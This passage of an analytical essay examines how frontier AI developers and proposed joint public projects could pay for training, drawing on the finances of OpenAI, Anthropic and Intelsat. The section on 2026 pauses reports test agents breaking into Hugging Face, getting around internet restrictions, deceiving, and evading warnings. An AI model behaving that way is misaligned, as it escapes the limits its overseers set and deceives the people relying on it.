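| EFAI | No sum announced | 100m hours a year under study | – | €800m over five years, partly in kind |

### Unwilling, or not yet alarmed

These sums could mean that governments will not pay for a frontier developer. They have had a public estimate of the cost since 2024, and the only joint laboratory they have launched has about 2% of that amount. When they set out to build large computing sites, they asked private investors for two thirds of the money. At the summit where they launched EFAI, President Macron was already stressing the urgency of Europe's position, and von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, as HotNews.ro's *„Urgența”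 situației cu care se confruntă europenii* reports.

The other reading is that governments have paid what they usually pay for research, and would pay far more if they saw AI as a matter of national survival. Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces. In July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion on top of the ordinary seven-year budget. Few people would have predicted either sum a year earlier. No parliament has refused to fund a joint frontier-scale AI project, because none has yet voted on one.

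Both readings imply that governments would contribute small sums in calm years, so the sums so far are little help in deciding which is right. They are better evidence that a project needing tens of billions a year cannot count on getting the money from governments as they behave now, whatever those governments might do in a crisis.

A crisis might not produce a joint project either. Governments that see AI as a weapon may prefer to control it alone. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Funding driven by fear can also fall when the fear fades, as American funding for energy research did in the 1980s. It might pay for one very large cluster but not for its replacement four years later.

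The clearest test would be a shock, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down hospitals or power grids, or an American decision to cut allies off from the best models. If the second reading is right, governments should provide new money within months, probably from defence budgets and outside the normal cycle. If they responded only with more computing hours and appeals to investors, the first reading would look much stronger. A vote on a fully costed proposal would also help decide between the two readings, especially if members rejected the proposal even though it let them keep the model to themselves.

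Smaller signs should appear sooner. EFAI will name its contributors in 2027. If Finland and Poland, which border Russia and take defence very seriously, give more than their share of national income, that would suggest security already affects what states pay for AI, though with sums this small it could just as easily reflect which countries have a spare supercomputer. The EU's decision on the €4 billion for the gigafactories will test how willing governments are to pay in ordinary times. Approval would still leave Europe far from the frontier, but if governments will not find even that much over seven years, they seem unlikely to pay for a frontier developer without an emergency.

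## How sales pay for the next generation of models

AI companies already spend the sums that governments hesitate to promise. The money comes from customers, and from investors who expect more customers later, in a cycle that repeats with each model:

1. The developer trains a model.
2. It sells access, by subscription or by the amount each customer uses.
3. Out of this revenue it pays for inference and for the staff who build, sell and support the products.
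4. It spends the remainder on research compute and researchers for the next model.
5. If the remainder is too small, it raises the shortfall from investors or lenders.

As a formula, the next budget is

B = *m* × R + K

where R is revenue, *m* is the share of revenue left after serving customers, and K is new capital. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion and spends half of it on serving customers, so that *m* is 0.5. It has $10 billion left. If the next year of research costs $25 billion, it needs $15 billion of new capital.

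What happens after that depends on whether revenue grows faster than research costs. In the table, research costs double every year and *m* stays at 0.5.

| Year | Research budget | Left from sales, revenue triples yearly | New capital needed | Left from sales, revenue doubles yearly | New capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25bn | $10bn | $15bn | $10bn | $15bn |
| 2 | $50bn | $30bn | $20bn | $20bn | $30bn |
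| 3 | $100bn | $90bn | $10bn | $40bn | $60bn |
| 4 | $200bn | $270bn | None | $80bn | $120bn |

If revenue triples each year, investors put in $45 billion over three years, after which sales cover the whole budget. If revenue only doubles each year, sales continue to cover 40% of the budget and the developer needs more money from investors every year. When revenue grows by a factor *r* each year and research costs by a factor *g*, the share of costs that sales cover changes by a factor of *r*/*g* each year.

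R and K also tend to fall together, because investors supply capital in the hope of later sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI companies don't spend all their compute on training because a company with no revenue couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. This is a little too strong, since Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. But that is a tenth of the yearly cost of a research effort like Anthropic's.

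### Amodei's model-by-model account

In August 2025 Amodei explained to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, why a developer can lose more money every year and still have a good business. He suggested treating each model as a separate company. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his figures, which are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic's accounts.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
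|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $100m | –$100m |
| 2024 | $200m | $1bn | –$800m |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | –$8bn |

Each model earns twice what it cost to train. The company still loses money because, in the year it collects that revenue, it also pays for a successor that costs ten times as much to train.

Amodei left inference out of this version but included it when he spoke to Patel. In that example, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the successor, so it loses $7 billion that year. In the formula, R is $4 billion, *m* is 0.75 and K is $7 billion.

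Suppose a model earns *v* times its training cost after paying for inference, and its successor costs *g* times as much to train. The model pays for itself if *v* is more than 1, but the company breaks even only if *v* is at least *g*. In the 2025 version, *v* is 2 and *g* is 10. If training costs levelled off at $10 billion, *g* would fall to 1 and, with *v* still at 2, the company would make $10 billion a year. Amodei expects something like this once models cannot get any larger.

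The account fails if *v* drops as models become more expensive. This could happen, for example, if models stop improving. If customers paid no more for the $10 billion model than for the one before it, the developer would take in $2 billion and never recover the other $8 billion. Amodei mentioned this possibility and expected the business to return to its earlier size after a one-time loss.

A model might also sell for too short a time to repay its training cost. The $10 billion model is supposed to bring in $20 billion over a year, or $1.67 billion a month, so repayment would take six months, or eight if a quarter of revenue goes on inference. Dubach notes that the return might never arrive if an open-source model caught up within six months. Patel objected that a company that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins. If he is right,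 training the next model is partly a cost of keeping today's customers, and leaving it out overstates the current model's profit.

A price cut reduces what is left after inference by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue, because the cost of inference stays the same. If the $4 billion model sold at half the price to the same customers, it would bring in $2 billion, just enough to cover inference and training. To earn as much after inference as before the cut, the developer would have to sell three times as much. OpenAI has reduced the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose and that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Newer models can be cheaper to run, though, so a lower price doesn't always mean a lower *m*.

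Whether a model pays for itself also depends on what counts as its cost. If Amodei's $1 billion covered only the final training run, and that run was a third of the research spending, a model that earned twice its training cost would repay only two thirds of that spending.

### How much of their spending OpenAI and Anthropic cover from sales

K is easier to calculate than *m* because it equals total costs minus revenue, no matter how the company divides those costs between customers and research. The table shows operating costs where they are known, and cash spending (revenue plus cash burn) for the two forecasts.

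| | Revenue | Spending | Covered by sales | Shortfall | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | $34bn | 38% | $21bn | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10bn | $20.9bn | 48% | $10.9bn | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $35bn | $80bn | 44% | $45bn | Cash forecast, unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, 2027 | $105bn | $145bn | 72% | $40bn | Cash forecast, unnamed sources |
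| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | $1.2bn | $3.3bn | 35% | $2.1bn | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.3bn | $17.0bn | 96% | $0.7bn | Prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $17.5bn | 97% | $0.6bn | Company figures, unaudited |

TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) takes its third-quarter figures from press reports on an investor presentation. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a larger operating loss of $13.5 billion from the Financial Times, which would lower the share covered by sales to 43%. The difference may come from costs that the presentation left out, since its profit margins were "adjusted".

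The burn forecasts come from The Information, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI had originally expected to burn $25 billion that year, not $45 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), and it now expects 16% more revenue than before. If both earlier figures came from the same plan, expected sales rose by about $5 billion and expected spending by about $25 billion. The higher sales therefore would not reduce OpenAI's need for capital in 2026.

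Anthropic almost closed its gap within a year. Hindustan Times reports that it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June 2026. Of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year, $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that investors can exchange for shares. The charge grew because the company became more valuable.

Anthropic's *m* is uncertain. In the first half of 2026, the company spent at most $3.0 billion on inference for paying and free users, and about $8.0 billion on everything other than compute. If none of the $8.0 billion was for serving customers, *m* was 0.81, and if all of it was, *m* was 0.32. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%, which is within this range.

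These figures allow a rough test of Amodei's account. Anthropic had between $5.2 billion and $13.3 billion left after serving customers in those six months. It had spent $7.3 billion on compute in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. So the 2025 models had probably earned back that bill by June or were on course to do so within the year, although models trained in 2026 earned some of the money. Anthropic also avoided the large losses in Amodei's example, because its costs did not grow tenfold. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was almost four times that of a year earlier, while its revenue was 14 times as high.

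OpenAI's figures cannot settle the question in the same way. A company can report growing losses either because it is investing heavily in successors to profitable models or because its models never repay their cost.

Run rates can make either company look closer to covering its costs than it is. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that its run rate had passed $47 billion, but its revenue for the twelve months to September was $35 billion. One unnamed source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had reported in September, also from unnamed sources, that it was already close to $70 billion. OpenAI expects $13 billion of revenue in the last quarter of 2026. To end the year at a $70 billion run rate, it would have to take in about 45% of the quarter's revenue in December.

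### What investors have advanced

Thezvi notes from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used only $9.4 billion of investors' money. Its revenue since the start of 2025 was $20.9 billion, so customers had paid for more than two thirds of its total spending.

Investors have since supplied much more. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from selling shares to the public in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It raised another $26 billion privately from investors including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Several of these companies sell Anthropic chips or computing time, so they will get some of their money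 back as payment.

Together with the June balance, this gives Anthropic about $237 billion. In October the New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Observer's total for November was $900.9 billion. Anthropic's money would cover 29% of the first figure or 26% of the second, and most of the rest has to come from sales or more capital. Most of the money investors have provided is therefore for future spending.

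OpenAI depends on investors for its present costs as well. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). In the autumn it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times reported that it had raised about $15 billion and might not reach the lower target. OpenAI still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware. At the cash burn forecast for 2027, that would last two and a half years.

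### What selling costs a developer

A developer that sells its models has to buy chips to serve customers before it knows how many it will have. Amodei told Patel that data centres take one to two years to build or reserve. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half is used for inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for research, leaving a profit of $50 billion.

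If customers wanted only $90 billion worth of service, inference would need $30 billion of the compute. Researchers would have $70 billion instead of $50 billion, but the company would lose $10 billion. If customers wanted $240 billion worth, inference would need $80 billion of the compute, leaving researchers with only $20 billion. The company would make a $140 billion profit but could hardly develop its next model that year.

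Buying too much compute is more dangerous than buying too little. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. According to the Journal report, Anthropic must pay for much of the compute it has ordered from Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". These contracts make a delayed release more expensive, since the developer still owes the money if sales arrive late.

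Serving customers also takes staff and attention. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, so most users bring in little or nothing directly. In 2026 it has introduced advertising, tools for banks and a personal assistant called Dots. The people who build these products could in principle work on research or safety testing instead, although many have different skills.

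The third drawback of relying on sales is that they tie the developer to a release schedule. Customers can switch to a rival with a better model, and a developer that has promised investors growth needs new models to deliver it. Fortune (2026) notes that backers face more risk the longer AI companies take to become profitable.

### The price of delay

The price of holding back a finished model can be written as

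P = *d* × L + F

where *d* is the delay in months, L is the monthly revenue forgone, and F is the effect on fundraising. L is much smaller than total revenue, because customers keep paying for the older models. Anthropic took in about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have added 10%, each month of delay would cost $0.57 billion, minus the inference that the extra customers would have needed. Amodei has said that delaying releases for safety reasons cost Anthropic "several hundred million dollars". That is less than a week of revenue at its recent pace, though the company was smaller when some of those delays happened.

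L can grow during a long delay. Suppose a developer takes in $5 billion a month and new models raise this by 5% every month. Setting this growth back by one month costs $0.25 billion in the first month, and $4 billion over a year if the developer never catches up. The yearly figure is probably close to an upper limit, since developers often make up some of the lost time.

F can be larger than the lost sales. If Anthropic's shares had sold for 10% less in November, it would have received $7.9 billion less, about as much as it would lose from a 14-month delay at $0.57 billion a month. News about growth can move the price by that much. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. A developer therefore has the strongest financial reason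 to avoid bad news just before it raises money. F could also be a reason to delay a release, because a model that caused serious harm might frighten investors more than a delay would.

### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, even though both were raising money, so relying on revenue does not always force developers to release their models.

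In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered the training of its most capable models.

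OpenAI then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to be its best model. In internal tests, Astra was more capable than before but worse at staying within the limits users set, and OpenAI also found problems with deception, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. At about the same time, OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at roughly a fifth of Astra's price. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*, relaying France 24, describes Sol as the latest step in a price war with Anthropic.

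The release of Sol is consistent with commercial pressure, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI lowered its safety standards, because the new Sol was safer than the previous one. It failed 4.3% of the time in a stress test of computer use, down from 17.4%. It still tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, down from 64.4%. Astra did better on both tests, apparently in the GPT-6 version already on sale.

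OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer losing billions of dollars a quarter can still hold back an important release. But OpenAI probably gave up little revenue by doing so. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and Sol came close to Astra's performance on many tasks. Even without the shelved model, OpenAI later forecast 30% more revenue for the last quarter of 2026 than for the third. It also had a commercial reason to withhold a model that ignored instructions, because businesses would not want to give such a model access to their systems.

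The effect on fundraising is harder to judge. OpenAI lowered the target for its funding round after shelving the model, but a sharp fall in technology shares in early November could explain the lower target just as well.

Anthropic delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from its data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company first wanted better protection against theft of the weights. Better security protects the public from criminals who might misuse the model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

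When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure." He added that the share sale had strengthened its finances, which should make the promise easier to keep. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, however, Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

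The public also sees only some of the decisions. A company that shelves a model may announce it, but one that releases a model despite doubts about its safety has little reason to say so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from three or four known delays how often companies put revenue ahead of safety concerns.

A better test would be a developer that was short of cash, had no good substitute to sell, and found a danger that its customers would not notice. OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than $100 billion in reserve in 2026, so neither was short of cash. OpenAI could run short fairly quickly. If its revenue doubled in 2027 instead of tripling and it kept to its spending plans, it would burn $75 billion that year. At that rate, the cash it held in September 2026 would last 16 months.

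## Treaty organisations that sell a service, and the AI designs based on them

States could own a joint project and still pay for it out of sales. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, worked roughly this way from 1964 to 2001.

### How money moved through Intelsat

Each member government named a "signatory", usually the national telephone authority, to invest in Intelsat and buy capacity from it. The American signatory was COMSAT, a company Congress created in 1962. Forethought reports that COMSAT raised $200 million (about $2 billion in today's money) by selling shares, and that investors wanted more shares than it offered. Much of the capital from the largest member, the United States, therefore came from private investors. Taxpayers had already paid for a lot of the early research through NASA and the US Department of Defense.

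Intelsat's permanent rules took effect in 1973. Under the operating agreement, which the Cypriot legal database CyLaw reproduces, Intelsat owned the satellites and each signatory contributed capital in proportion to its investment share. The money went round in a cycle:

1. Signatories paid for new satellites according to their shares.
2. Everyone who used the satellites, including the signatories, paid for the capacity.
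3. Intelsat spent this revenue on running costs, then repaid the signatories' capital, and paid them what was left as a return.
4. Once a year Intelsat reset the shares to match each signatory's use, and signatories whose shares had grown paid those whose shares had shrunk.

Suppose a satellite system costs 100 units, lasts five years and needs 10 units a year to run. Three signatories share it, and Intelsat sets its prices to take in 40 units a year.

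| | Signatory A | Signatory B | Signatory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use and of capital | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Capital paid at the start | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Charges paid each year | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Repayment and return received each year | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Net payment each year | 6 | 3 | 1 |

If Intelsat doubled its prices and use stayed the same, A would pay 48 a year and get 42 back, so its net payment would still be 6. The price hardly matters to members whose shares match their use, because they are paying themselves. The outside money came from international callers and broadcasters, who paid the telephone authorities. Intelsat was closer to a cooperative than to a company like Anthropic, and its members' capital was much like an assessed contribution based on use.

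The signatories also bore the losses. If revenue fell short, their return shrank first. If revenue did not cover running costs, Intelsat's board could draw on reserves, borrow, or require the signatories to pay in more capital. The agreement capped the capital they could have at stake, at first at $500 million, and the board could raise the cap by only a tenth without their approval. A project whose costs tripled every year would reach such a cap almost immediately.

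Each country's share of the votes also depended on its use of the satellites. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and under the 1964 rules its share could not fall below 50.5%. To pass a budget, it needed another 12.5% from its partners, or 8.5% if they had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a budget but not block it permanently. From 1973 the American share could not exceed 40%, however much the United States used the satellites.

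### Growth, prices and the sale in 2001

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Forethought says Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Demand was also unusually predictable because people were already making international calls, and Intelsat used records of that traffic to estimate the first shares.

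Governments also protected this income. The United States pressed AT&T, which carried almost all of the country's international calls, to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new cables wherever both were practical. The 1964 rules also kept members from setting up regional satellite systems. Intelsat's sales therefore depended partly on its owners' power to keep competitors away.

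Intelsat's yearly charge for one end of a telephone circuit still fell from about $32,000 in 1965 to less than $5,000 by the early 1980s, a drop of roughly 95% after inflation. Each new generation of satellites carried far more calls, so the cost per call fell. The cost per answer is falling in AI too, but unlike a frontier AI developer, Intelsat did not have to spend several times as much on each generation to keep up with a rival.

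Intelsat's pricing rules eventually became a weakness. The preamble to the 1971 agreement, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), repeats the principle that satellite communication should be available "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". Customers paid the same rate on busy routes across the Atlantic as on quiet routes to poor countries, so the busy routes subsidised the quiet ones. Suppose 100 customers on busy routes cost 6 units each to serve, 50 on quiet routes cost 16 each, and all pay 10. Intelsat takes in 1,500 and spends 1,400. If a competitor forces the price down to 7, Intelsat takes in only 1,050 and loses 350.

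Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut its prices in rich countries, and under its rules it then had to cut them everywhere. The end of the Cold War also removed much of America's reason for supporting a global network. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company, which went bankrupt in 2020.

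A small treaty body, ITSO, remained to look after the public purposes. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes how it protects the members' interest in the radio frequencies that the company uses. ITSO may have to act if the company gives up the frequencies, sells them or goes bankrupt. Members of an AI project who planned to privatise it would need a similar safeguard for its model weights.

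### A patent office, a navigation system and a bank

The European Patent Office shows that selling a service can work well when customers have few alternatives. The office, set up under a 1973 convention, has 39 member states and is funded by fees from inventors and companies. It receives around 200,000 applications a year and spends more than €2 billion. After it grants a patent, the owner pays yearly renewal fees to each country where the patent applies, and that country passes half to the office. The members therefore receive income instead of paying contributions. If fees fell short, the office could ask them for special contributions, which it would have to repay with interest.

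The office sells a legal right that only states can create. Inventors can apply to each national office separately, but those who want protection in many countries usually find the joint office cheaper. Its main cost is examiners, and that cost does not triple in a year. The fees give the office and its members a financial reason to grant weak patents. An AI project that depended on sales would have a similar reason to release a model that needed more testing.

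A consortium of eight companies was supposed to pay about two thirds of the cost of putting the satellites in place for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and earn it back from users. But the American GPS was already free, and nobody could say how much users would pay for a more accurate signal. The companies wanted the public to carry more of this risk, and in 2007 EU governments ended the negotiations. They put €3.4 billion from the EU budget into satellite navigation for the years up to 2013, partly from unspent farm money. Galileo's basic signal is now free as well. A joint AI project would be in a similar position if companies gave away models nearly as good as its own.

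The World Bank lends to governments and borrows most of the money from investors. Its members have paid in a little over $20 billion. They have also pledged around $300 billion of callable capital, which they owe only if the bank cannot repay its own lenders. The bank has never called this capital. Because it has this guarantee and its borrowers nearly always repay, it has been able to borrow more than ten times what its members have paid in, at low interest rates.

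Callable capital would suit finance ministries, since they normally do not count a pledge as spending until it is called. But the project would still need income to repay its loans. Suppose a joint AI project borrowed $30 billion every year at 5% interest and repaid each loan over four years, about the useful life of its chips. Each loan would cost $8.5 billion a year to repay. By the fifth year the project would be repaying four loans at once, for $34 billion a year, which is more than it was borrowing. Loans backed by callable capital could fund a project for its first few years. After that it would need customers, or its members would have to pay what they had pledged, which would be a very large contribution.

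### Three sets of financial terms

Forethought adapted Intelsat's system of shares to AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations as a sequel to the €31.5 billion budget it had published earlier, would have a publicly funded laboratory also earn licence fees and rent. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), would leave development to companies and open their shares to the whole world.

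| | Forethought | Petropoulos and colleagues | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays at the start | Founding governments, by buying shares | The EU, member states and some companies | Private and public buyers of shares |
| Who bears the first loss | Shareholders who paid, above all the United States | Mainly taxpayers in the contributing states | Shareholders |
| Who receives profit | Shareholders, including some countries that paid nothing | The project, unless its board pays profit out to members | Shareholders, after the host country has taxed it |
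| What pays for the next model | Share sales at first, then revenue or new payments by members | New contributions, with licence fees and rent on top | Revenue and new investors |

### Forethought's shares

In Forethought's proposal of January 2026, the United States holds 52% of the shares. Eight other founders hold 15% between them: the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% is for countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models of their own. Half of that is divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help to pay for successive training runs, but only countries can vote.

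The founders invest in proportion to their shares, while the countries in good standing seem to get their shares free. Until the project sells some of the 23% it can sell, the United States would therefore provide 78% of the capital, almost the same as NASA's share of the Space Station's shared costs. If buyers later took all of the 23% at the price the founders had paid, the American contribution would fall to 58% of the capital, which is still more than its 52% share of the profit.

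Share sales could pay for large training runs only if buyers valued the project very highly. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project's runs to be perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. The table shows what buyers would have to believe if the project used the 23% to pay for three runs, each costing about three times as much as the one before.

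| Cost of the run | Shares sold | Value of the whole project implied by the sale |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 7% | $1.4 trillion |
| $300bn | 8% | $3.8 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 8% | $12.5 trillion |

The last value is more than six times the highest value prospective buyers put on Anthropic in October 2026. After the third sale, the project would have no reserved shares left. It could issue new ones, but the United States would lose its majority after about four new shares for every hundred existing ones, unless it bought some of them. The project would have to fund the fourth run from revenue or further payments by the founders. It would probably depend on revenue much earlier, because private buyers would pay for the first 7% only if they expected the project to earn a profit.

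Forethought's shares also do not follow use. Intelsat's did, which made its prices harmless to its members. If the United States accounted for 30% of the use and held 52% of the shares, it would gain from high prices, while a country with 10% of the use and 1% of the shares would lose. The proposal reduces the problem by giving countries in good standing cheap but restricted access through an API.

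Under the proposal, deploying a model needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block it. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, four of them would together bear only 7.5% of the profit lost to a delay, so they would have much less reason than the United States to hurry. However, the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two thirds of the votes, so the eight smaller founders could not block deployment even if they all voted together.

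Forethought concedes that it might be "politically quite difficult" for governments to invest $1 trillion in a single project, let alone $10 trillion. It suggests starting soon, while training runs are cheaper, and using powers that cost governments little cash. They could promise to buy chips years ahead, which would give manufacturers the confidence to expand, and they could make it easier to build power stations and data centres. Forethought also expects governments to act very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever lacks it could lose all influence.

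An early start would not help for long if costs kept multiplying, and a promise to buy chips costs little only until the chips arrive. The argument based on alarm about AI is stronger, but Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, it expects cost-sharing to matter more to the United States, which would be relying on partners who felt little urgency.

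### Public money with licences and rent

Petropoulos and colleagues want secure public commitments to provide most of the initial money. Countries that host computing sites could pay for their own infrastructure, and a few companies, such as drug makers that need a secure place to run AI, might invest early. Petropoulos and colleagues also propose three less predictable sources, for which they advise budgeting cautiously: company funding for particular research programmes, licence fees for models, and rent for spare computing capacity.

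The laboratory's income from its models would rise with the risk they posed. At first it would publish its models for anyone to use, and would earn nothing directly from them. If a model was too risky to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified firms, which would run it for their own customers. If a model posed extreme security risks, the laboratory would serve customers itself. According to the proposal, revenue from this last stage could exceed what the research programmes need.

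Licensing spares the laboratory the cost of inference but leaves much of the revenue with the licensees. Suppose a licensee has sales of €10 billion, spends €5 billion on inference and €2 billion on staff and marketing, and keeps no profit. The laboratory gets the remaining €3 billion, or 30% of sales. At that rate, licensees would need sales of €28 billion a year to cover the Centre's long-run cost of about €8.3 billion a year. That is nearly as much as OpenAI expects in revenue for 2026.

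Renting out chips would bring in less. The Centre's budget assumes that the planned cluster of 400,000 chips is busy 80% of the time. If the laboratory could rent out every idle hour at €3 per chip, it would earn €2.1 billion a year, a fifth of the average yearly budget. That is an upper limit, because chips also stand idle for repairs and between jobs. The laboratory could earn more by renting out chips that its researchers need, but this would slow their research.

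The legal form would be a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for partnerships between public and private members. Members receive surplus revenue only if the governing board decides to pay it out, so profit would normally go back into research. The next model would not depend on sales as long as members kept paying. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the first €35 billion "cannot sustain operations indefinitely", partly because the chips would need replacing, and they call for long-term commitments like those behind CERN. If licences sold well, though, finance ministries would be tempted to cut their contributions by the same amount, and the laboratory could become dependent on revenue without anyone having decided that it should.

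Many Europeans doubt that the laboratory could compete at all. A week before the blueprint came out, OpenAI and its partners had announced a $100 billion investment in American data centres. The blueprint calls such doubts defeatism. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had produced very good models with comparatively little money, and argues that new training methods had given newcomers an opening. Money and compute still matter, it says, but the richest developer won't necessarily win. That was a fair view in early 2025, but the leaders' spending on compute has since multiplied. DeepSeek is better evidence that a laboratory can follow the leaders cheaply than that it can overtake them, and customers pay less for a model that is slightly behind.

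### Shares for anyone

Bostrom calls his model "open global investment" and says the present situation already roughly matches it. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under government rules. People, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy shares, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 was a step toward this model.

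The model needs no state funding, which Bostrom counts as one of its main advantages over an Intelsat for AGI. Shareholders bear the losses and receive the profits that remain after the host country's taxes. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, a company with a profit of $100 billion would pay the US government $21 billion, even if the government owned no shares. If Germany held 10% of the shares, it would be entitled to $7.9 billion instead of $10 billion. Bostrom accepts that other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style treaty for this reason.

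Investors' voting power need not be proportional to the money they put in. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each, while special shares have 1,000 votes each and the same right to profit. If 1% of the shares were special, the holders of the special shares would have 91% of the votes. A company could give these shares to people or institutions that cared more about safety than income, but it could also give them to founders who cared about neither.

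Of the three designs, this one relies most on sales, so the company would bear all the revenue lost by delaying a release. To soften this, Bostrom mentions that the company could register as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more freedom to put other goals ahead of profit, and that the host government could forbid a release. He also acknowledges that a listed company would find it awkward to tell financial analysts it had given up billions of dollars on ethical grounds.

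Foreign investors might reasonably fear that the United States would seize a company once it had built AGI. Bostrom replies that the American constitution requires compensation for confiscated property and lets foreigners sue for it, whereas Congress can override a treaty with a later law. A summary of the debate, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, adds his observation that investors still buy many American government bonds, so they seem to trust the country to honour its financial commitments. But the government would be far more tempted to seize a company that controlled the most powerful technology in the world than to default on ordinary debts, and Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres abroad as a precaution.

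Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objects that the model would give an enormous windfall to the founders and early investors of AI companies, whom he blames for increasing the risk of human extinction. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom answers that these people followed the existing rules and that society should be reluctant to punish them afterwards. He suggests that governments could still tax the largest gains more, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. That tax would miss almost everyone Dai has in mind, since someone who owned a tenth of a company worth $2 trillion would have gained at most $200 billion.

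## Whether the scale forces a joint project to sell

The argument that a joint project would have to sell its models runs as follows:

1. The project must match the largest private developers.
2. The cost of matching them will outgrow what states contribute.
3. Only sales can fill the gap.
4. So the project must sell.

The Centre for Future Generations came close to this argument in 2024. It expected a small public investment to produce inferior models that hardly anyone used. It also thought the EU could not realistically take €30–35 billion from its existing budget, and suggested that member states borrow the money together. In that case, it wrote, the institute would have to "pay for itself".

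Even if every premise is true, members could let the project fall behind or close it, so the conclusion is only that the project must sell to stay at the frontier.

### How much scale a project needs

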